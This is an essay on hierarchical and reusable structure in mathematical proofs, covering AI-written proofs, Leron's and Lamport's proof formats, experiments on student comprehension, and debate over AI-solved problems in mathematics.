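Storing answers saves work for whoever produces the explanation. A recursive program that computes F(10) without storing results repeats many of the same additions, but if it stores each result, it needs only nine. Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe the same choice for automated provers. A recursive search uses little memory but can take exponentially long, while a search that keeps every clause it derives can reuse them all but may need exponential memory. For the hard examples above, a method that keeps only short clauses avoids both problems and finishes in polynomial time.

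It therefore seems sensible to store results that are short and likely to be reused. But a stored answer is safe to reuse only if the question means the same thing in both places. An answer to "is N prime?" doesn't apply where N is defined differently. A careful system would store each statement with its context, which would reveal differences between some answers that look identical.

The stronger version of HCH addresses this problem of context with pointers. Without them, finding F(10) by the usual rule would take 177 people, including the one who first receives the question. With them, the person working on F(10) can ask someone for F(9), then ask that person whom they consulted about F(8). If everyone passes pointers along, eleven people are enough. Unlike a stored number, a pointer also lets people ask follow-up questions of the person who worked on F(8). But the tasks are no longer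 independent, and a person who receives many pointers must use some of their limited time to decide whom to ask.

### AI proofs that go back to the foundations

AI systems can now write long proofs, so how well they reuse results matters. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs with mathlib. For each proof, Aryal worked out how much shorter it could be if every repeated piece appeared once. The AI proofs achieved 31% of this possible saving, compared with 73% in mathlib. Automated tactics, which fill in routine steps, account for part of the difference. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%.

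The AI proofs also stated many intermediate claims that saved no space. Aryal found that 40% of the AI proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the proofs in mathlib. Those claims may still help a reader. The better of Harth's two trees for the exercise about T² + T + I also had an intermediate claim that it used only once, and that claim helped by giving the judge less to consider at a time. Aryal measured the detailed proofs that Lean checks, which people rarely read.

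In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to prove in words all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The models did not see any human proofs. The researchers then compared the models' proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

| | Heath's text | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
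|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Total citations | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Share of citations that go to definitions and basic assumptions | 13% | about 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Proofs that take a different route from Heath's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

Li and colleagues call the AI style "building from the ground up". Their clearest example is Proposition 18 of Book V. It implies, for instance, that if 2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6, then 2 + 3 is to 3 as 4 + 6 is to 6. Heath's proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems. The AI proof cites none of them and works directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. A reader who knows the three theorems will probably prefer Heath's proof, while someone who has just learned the definition might prefer the AI proof.

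Most of the other proofs differ less from Heath's than the 40% suggests. About 68% of the Opus proofs follow the same route as Heath's but differ in how much detail they cite, often by naming a basic assumption that Heath leaves implicit. The Opus proofs also cite more earlier theorems in total, roughly 2,100 compared with 1,640 in Heath's text. Theorems make up a smaller share of the citations because citations of definitions and basic assumptions rose much faster, from about 250 to 1,400. So much of the time the models cited both theorems and foundations, and they did not generally replace theorems with arguments from the foundations.

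The proofs that take a different route are better evidence of rebuilding. On average, 47% of the items that only the AI cited were among the results that Heath's citations depend on. In these cases the AI went back to material that Euclid had already used to prove a later theorem. Some overlap is likely anyway, because everything in the *Elements* depends on a small set of assumptions.

Li and colleagues also checked those proofs for steps that each looked sound but placed points or angles in incompatible positions. They found 11 such cases among 381 different-route proofs from the three Opus runs. A judge who looked at one step at a time could easily have accepted all 11. The automated checks found no errors of any kind in the two newer models' proofs.

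When Li and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems, its choices hardly changed. Giving it easier access to the earlier theorems brought its citations slightly closer to Heath's, but at least 42% were still to definitions and basic assumptions. Li and colleagues suggest that training on human proofs, or rewarding the use of established results, might work better.

They also expect the AI proofs to be harder to read, because the citations reach further back and depend more on each other. That is plausible, but they did not test how well readers understand the proofs. Two of the researchers read some of the proofs, but only to confirm the results of the automated checks. A proof that names every assumption may bore a mathematician but help a beginner, and only experiments with readers can show how often each happens.

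## Whether people understand hierarchical explanations better

Harth thinks textbooks would be better if they explained proofs as trees. Some mathematics educators have recommended a similar format since the 1980s, and researchers have compared this format with ordinary proofs in experiments with students.

### Proofs in levels

In 1983 Uri Leron, a mathematics educator, proposed writing proofs in levels. The top level gives the main ideas, the next explains how to carry out each one, and lower levels fill in the details. Between levels, the writer can explain why the proof takes the approach it does. Leron recommended the format mainly for long, complicated proofs and knew of no way to prove or disprove that it helped.

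Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested it with two proofs, one of them Leron's own example. It concerns primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. Leron calls such numbers triadic, and calls numbers that leave a remainder of 1 monadic. The claim is that there are infinitely many triadic primes. In slightly shortened form, the proof goes like this:

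- Level 1: Suppose there are only finitely many triadic primes, p₁ = 3, p₂, …, pₙ. We will construct a number M such that (a) none of these primes divides M, and (b) some triadic prime divides M. That prime is missing from the list, which is a contradiction.
- Between levels: How should we choose M? It is natural to try 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1, but this may not have property (b). M could itself be prime, so it should be triadic, which suggests 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 3. Unfortunately 3 divides that number. We can fix this by leaving 3 out of the product.
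- Level 2: Let M = 4p₂…pₙ + 3, which is triadic. For (a), dividing M by any of p₂, …, pₙ leaves a remainder of 3, and 3 does not divide M because it does not divide 4p₂…pₙ. For (b), if all the prime factors of M were monadic, M would be monadic too (Level 3), but it is triadic.
- Level 3: A product of monadic numbers is monadic, because (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1.

If the list were 3, 7, 11 and 19, M would be 5,855, which equals 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 is a triadic prime not on the list.

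This is close to a debate tree, except for the passage between levels. Level 1 explains the claim using (a), (b) and the statement that together they give a contradiction, and Level 2 explains (a) and (b). The passage between levels explains how someone might have thought of M. It doesn't belong in a debate tree because it doesn't support the claim, and a judge doesn't need to know it.

The levelled version also skips a small step that the ordinary version includes. Since 2 is neither monadic nor triadic, the argument for (b) has to rule it out as a factor of M, which is easy because M is odd.

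### Numbered steps

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed a similar format. In *How to Write a Proof*, he describes getting lost in the details of long proofs and borrowing the programmers' solution of arranging complicated things in a hierarchy.

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, rewrites a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The result is that a function f with a positive slope everywhere in an interval is increasing on that interval. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval and uses the Mean Value Theorem to find a point x between them where the slope f′(x) equals (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). This is positive, so f(b) > f(a). Lamport divides the proof into five numbered steps, and expands the second one as follows:

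- 2\. Some point x between a and b has slope (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
  - 2.1. The function f is differentiable from a to b, meaning that it has a slope at every point there.
  - 2.2. f is continuous on [a, b], meaning that it has no jumps.
  - 2.3. Q.E.D., by 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.

Every list in this format ends with a "Q.E.D." step, which shows that the earlier steps prove the claim above them. Harth's implication statement serves the same purpose. Spivak's proof has no such step; it ends at f(b) > f(a), so the reader has to work out why this shows that f is increasing.

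Lamport decides how much detail to include by imagining a curious child who keeps asking "Why?" The answer for step 2.2 is a theorem that appears 36 pages earlier in Spivak's book, but the proof never mentions that theorem. Each added detail makes an ordinary proof harder to follow, whereas Lamport's format lets readers skip the details they don't want, especially on a screen where they can open and close each step.

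Lamport hopes the format will also prevent mistakes, and gives an example from John Kelley's topology textbook. The book has a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which says that if each of two sets A and B can be paired one-to-one with part of the other, then all of A can be paired one-to-one with all of B. Lamport had written five pages of a more detailed version before he noticed that Kelley's proof was wrong. Years later, he reread the proof and could find nothing wrong, but when he began writing it out in numbered steps, he found the error again within minutes.

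Ayala-Rincón and Silva explain the error in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*. Kelley counts the "ancestors" of each element, the elements that lead to it by following the two pairings. He claims that the pairing from A to B takes every element with an even number of ancestors to one with an odd number. But if that pairing takes a to b and the other takes b back to a, then a and b have the same two ancestors, a and b, so both have an even number.

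This story suggests that writing a proof as a tree helps the writer check it, but it is one anecdote from the format's inventor and is not evidence that readers understand the result better. Ayala-Rincón and Silva add that an audience liked a talk based on a proof in this format. The speaker ran out of time but could still explain all the main steps and leave the details to the slides.

### Students who read proofs in levels

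Fuller and colleagues began with interviews, using the proof about triadic primes and a proof that x = 0 is the only solution of x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x. In the second proof, moving everything to one side gives f(x) = x³ − 3x² + 5x − sin x. The slope of f is 3(x − 1)² + 2 − cos x, which is always positive because cos x is never more than 1. So f keeps increasing and can be zero only once, at x = 0.

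Fourteen of the 18 students (12 in a pilot and six in the main interviews) complained that the levelled proofs "jumped around". A reader meets a claim in Level 1, its justification in Level 2 and a lemma for that justification in Level 3. By Level 3, one student had forgotten what claim 2c was and had to keep going back and drawing arrows. Another found that each level referred to something from a different level.

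Five of the 18 students liked the summary in Level 1, and four did not. None of the six pilot students who read only the triadic proof in levels liked it. One student in the main group called the format "a disaster, to be blunt", but had managed to follow the calculus proof because its method was familiar. Fuller and colleagues suggest that a summary helps readers who already know the method. Other readers may need Level 2 to understand Level 1, which would defeat the purpose of putting the summary first.

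The larger comparison was done online with 300 mathematics students, mostly in their third or fourth year, from 50 top-ranked American departments. Each student read one of the two proofs, either in the ordinary form or in levels, and then answered questions without looking back at it.

| Question | Calculus proof, ordinary (67 students) | Calculus proof, levels (135) | Triadic proof, ordinary (33) | Triadic proof, levels (65) |
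|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the better summary | 63% | 76%* | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the idea to another problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Say how the proof justifies a claim | 85% and 85% | 88% and 80% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63%* |

*Statistically significant difference from the ordinary form. The calculus proof had two questions about justification.*

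Students who read the proofs in levels were better at recognising a summary of each proof, but the difference was significant only for the calculus proof. They did worse on five of the seven other questions. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the nine tests are independent, there is about a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level even if the format makes no difference.

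The largest difference, 91% versus 63%, may partly reflect how the researchers worded the question. Students had to choose which of two passages illustrated the proof if 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes. One passage, apparently the intended answer, followed the ordinary proof almost line by line. The other contained a factorization of 5,855 and a remark that 1,171 is triadic, which resembles property (b) in Leron's Level 1. A student who had read the levelled version could easily have preferred the second passage. Fuller and colleagues also note that the ordinary version gives a step-by-step procedure once the reader has M, while the levelled version spreads these steps out.

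About half of the students who read the proof in levels received a description of the format before reading, while the others saw only the proof. The description made students like the format more. Of those who received it, 33 viewed the format favourably and 21 unfavourably, compared with 20 and 37 of those who did not. The description did not improve their scores.

Fuller and colleagues leave open the possibility that levels are useful. The students had years of practice with ordinary proofs and almost none with levels, and they read for only a short time. The results might have been different in lectures, or if both formats had been used together. Some reviewers thought the levelled proof about triadic primes was needlessly complicated. For unfamiliar methods, Fuller and colleagues suggest presenting the proof in the ordinary way and summarising it afterwards.

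The complaint about jumping around may also come more from Leron's layout than from the tree structure. Leron finishes each level before starting the next, so a claim can be far from its justification. Lamport puts the smaller steps directly under the claim they support, an arrangement the experiment did not test. Both proofs were also short enough to read whole, whereas Leron had longer ones in mind. The study offers some support for Harth's suggestion about textbooks as far as putting an outline first, but no evidence that the format helps readers understand individual steps.

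### Explanations from the teacher

If readers struggle because a proof's steps lack explanations, a teacher could supply them. Lara Alcock, who taught analysis at Loughborough University, created "e-Proofs" to do this. An e-Proof shows a whole proof on a series of screens. Each screen uses boxes, arrows and grey text to draw attention to certain lines, and students can play a recording that explains them. In one survey, 38 students gave e-Proofs an average rating of 25.5 out of 32.

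Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, report what students learned. In the first experiment, 49 students spent 15 minutes studying an unfamiliar theorem, either as an e-Proof or on paper without the extra explanations. They took a test immediately and again two weeks later. Roy (2014), in *Evaluating novel pedagogy in higher education*, gives the average scores out of 18:

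| | Immediately | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| e-Proof | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Proof on paper | 10.4 | 9.4 |

The e-Proof group forgot significantly more. If the researchers had given only the first test, they would have concluded that e-Proofs did no harm and that students liked them. According to Roy, the paper group had a sheet of relevant definitions and theorems while studying the proof. This may have made the comparison less fair by helping them connect the proof to what they already knew.

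A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 34 students. Readers' eyes stop briefly at one point after another, and longer stops usually mean more effort. The stops lasted 301 milliseconds on average for ordinary proofs, 300 for e-Proofs with the recording on, and 287 for e-Proofs with the recording off. Roy and colleagues suggest that students relied on the recorded explanations and put less effort into reading the text when the recording was off. Every student read the ordinary proofs first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison between ordinary proofs and e-Proofs, but it is less likely to explain the difference between recording on and recording off.

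A debate tree may have the same drawback for a learner. The first debater has an explanation ready for every statement the judge might find too hard, so a student who reads the tree has fewer gaps to fill. Roy and colleagues note that a student can understand each explanation when they hear it and still not connect it to what they already know.

### Explanations from the student

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, trained students to read proofs differently, without changing the proofs. The 15-to-20-minute training teaches students to identify the main idea in each line and explain the line using earlier parts of the proof or what they already know. Students see an example, then practise on another proof.

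The first experiment used an ordinary proof of the theorem about triadic primes. Of 76 students, half received the training, and half read about the history of right-angled triangles. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average, and the others 14.2. The effect size was 0.95, so the gap was nearly one standard deviation. When talking through the proof line by line, trained students gave about twice as many real explanations, an average of 11.5 against 5.8. They were also less likely to say only that a line made sense or that they didn't understand it.

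In the second experiment, students read silently, and the trained students again did better, scoring 7.6 out of 10 compared with 5.6 for the others. Their eyes also stopped for longer and moved between lines more often, as we would expect if they were looking for the earlier lines that justified each new one.

The third experiment tested the training in real lectures with 107 first-year students. The control group read advice on time management instead. The effect size was 0.41 on a proof students read straight after the training, and 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later. These gains are less than half as large as in the laboratory, but the second shows that students retained the skill and could use it on a new proof.

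A student who explains a line of a proof to themselves works out part of the tree, because they have to find which earlier statements support the line and why those statements are enough. But the student chooses which explanations to add and can skip the ones they don't need. Fuller and colleagues saw little improvement when they presented proofs in levels, while Hodds and colleagues saw a clear improvement when they trained students to explain proofs to themselves. However, the two studies used different students, tests and conditions, and neither combined the training with a levelled proof. Students trained to look for justifications might get more out of a levelled proof than the untrained students did.

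Self-explanation does not always help. Hodds and colleagues cite a study in which children who had already received good instruction on the concepts gained nothing more from prompts to explain. Students' own explanations can also be wrong. In one approach, students explain as much as they can but may consult a teacher's explanation when they need one.

### When repetition helps a reader

Hodds and colleagues report a 1994 study of 13- and 14-year-olds who were learning about the circulation of the blood. One group read a text twice, and the other explained it to themselves while reading. The group that self-explained learned significantly more. So rereading is probably not the best use of a student's time, although this comparison does not show whether a second reading is better than none.

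Repeating material that a learner already has can make learning worse, which educational psychologists call the redundancy effect. A common explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and comparing the two versions uses up some of that capacity. Designers of teaching materials therefore often avoid showing a passage on screen while a voice reads out the same words. Alcock's e-Proofs followed this advice, so redundancy of that kind does not explain their poor results.

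Whether something is redundant depends on the reader. In experiments in the 1990s, written explanations helped beginners learn to read electrical diagrams but hindered the same trainees once they had more experience. Danielle McNamara and colleagues found a related pattern in 1996 when they varied how fully a text about heart disease spelled out the connections between its sentences. Readers who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller version. Readers who knew more did better on inference questions after reading the version with gaps, apparently because the gaps made them think about the connections themselves.

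These findings suggest that repeating an explanation in a debate tree mostly wastes the time of a reader who remembers the first copy. A reader who has forgotten it, or never fully understood it, may be glad to see it again. The students who complained that levelled proofs jumped around had the opposite problem, because they had to search for claims that the proof stated only once. Repeating a result without its explanation, as with the Fibonacci numbers, would save them the search.

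The same findings are relevant to how far to divide a proof. The best tree for a judge has leaves that the judge can verify, and dividing them further does no harm. But a reader who already finds a step obvious has to read or skip the extra explanation. A printed textbook has to choose one level of detail for everyone, while a proof on a screen can offer several.

### Proofs a reader can explore

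*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets readers test each step of a proof on numbers they choose. AI models translate a written proof into Lean and link each sentence to the matching part of the Lean proof. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime if x is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can move a slider to x = 2, where x² − 1 is 3, a prime, and find the step that fails. The factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1) becomes 1 × 3, which is why the theorem requires x to be greater than 2. Clicking on a claim shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it.

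Sixteen computer science students tried both this interface and a written proof accompanied by the Gemini chatbot. They spent 15 minutes with each, studying a different pair of theorems, and then answered questions from memory. One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square; when n is 1, it is 25. If p is n(n + 3), then (n + 1)(n + 2) is p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1, or (p + 1)².

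| | Explorable proof | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness of answers, out of 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Instructor preferred the student's description of the first pair of theorems | 77.5% of comparisons | 22.5% |
| Instructor preferred the student's description of the second pair | 90% | 10% |
| Proof steps placed in the correct position in a puzzle | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The graders did not know which tool a student had used. Students gave better answers with the explorable proofs, but they were no better at putting the steps of a proof in order (the small difference in the last row could easily be chance). It therefore seems unlikely that their answers improved just because they had memorised the structure better.

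The study cannot show how much the tree itself helped. Students rated the worked examples as the most useful feature, at 3.6 out of 4, and gave 3.3 to looking up the earlier steps that a claim depends on. On average, they tried 10.8 examples but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, so the examples' main advantage may have been that they took little effort. Ten of the 12 students who agreed to be recorded used the links between steps, and 11 read some steps out of order. Jumping around may bother students less when they choose to do it than when the page requires it.

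Kambhamettu and colleagues did not include a delayed test, and the harm from e-Proofs appeared only on such a test. They tried to remove only incidental work, such as keeping track of values, and leave students to work out why each step is true. They acknowledge that doing the calculations by hand may be useful practice for beginners. So far, the method works only for fairly simple proofs about numbers. On one proof that they checked, the system correctly found 19 of the 22 links between steps. A wrong link could mislead readers who trust it because Lean has checked the underlying proof.

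A similar experiment used the two-column proofs common in school geometry, which list statements on the left and reasons on the right. Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Proof*, grouped the information in these proofs around familiar patterns in the diagram. Secondary school students reasoned more accurately with this version than with an ordinary two-column proof, and were significantly better at finding and correcting mistakes. The experiment does not directly test a hierarchy of claims, because the groups are based on what students can recognise in the diagram. It does suggest that the choice of groups matters, as we would expect from Harth's idea of hiding complexity.

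### Correct proofs that few people understand

When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can be confident in the result even if no one has understood the argument. This lack of understanding has become a practical problem because AI systems now solve important open problems. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week earlier, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

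The Fields medallists accept that AI has become much better at mathematics. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they object to companies treating solved problems as a measure of their models' ability. For mathematicians, solving a problem is mainly a way to reach new ideas. After someone solves it, others usually give talks about the solution, discuss it and simplify it until it may be suitable for a textbook, which can take decades. The medallists complain that companies have announced some AI solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, identify what is new and credit earlier work. They also worry about students, who develop research skills by working on problems.

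Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. Nguyen points out that mathematicians already accept proofs that no one person can fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. An AI proof may also take many mathematicians to interpret, and Nguyen does not think this is necessarily a fault.

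The comparison is fair in terms of size. But people wrote the classification in parts, and each presumably understood at least their own part. An AI proof may start out with no one who understands it, so someone has to work through it afterwards. A good decomposition would make that work easier to share, since different people could study different lemmas. They would still need someone to explain how the lemmas fit together and why anyone would have thought of them, much as Leron does between levels.

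Timothy Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started by looking at the differences between cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He discovered that nth powers always lead in this way to a constant, n!, which is 6 for cubes. The attempt failed, but he learned a lot from it. This is one person's memory, but it fits what Hodds and colleagues found on a smaller scale, that students learn more from a proof when they do some of the reasoning themselves.

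Some institutions now ask for evidence of understanding as well as correctness. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers can use the video to judge whether at least one author understands the proof, which a successful check in Lean would not show.
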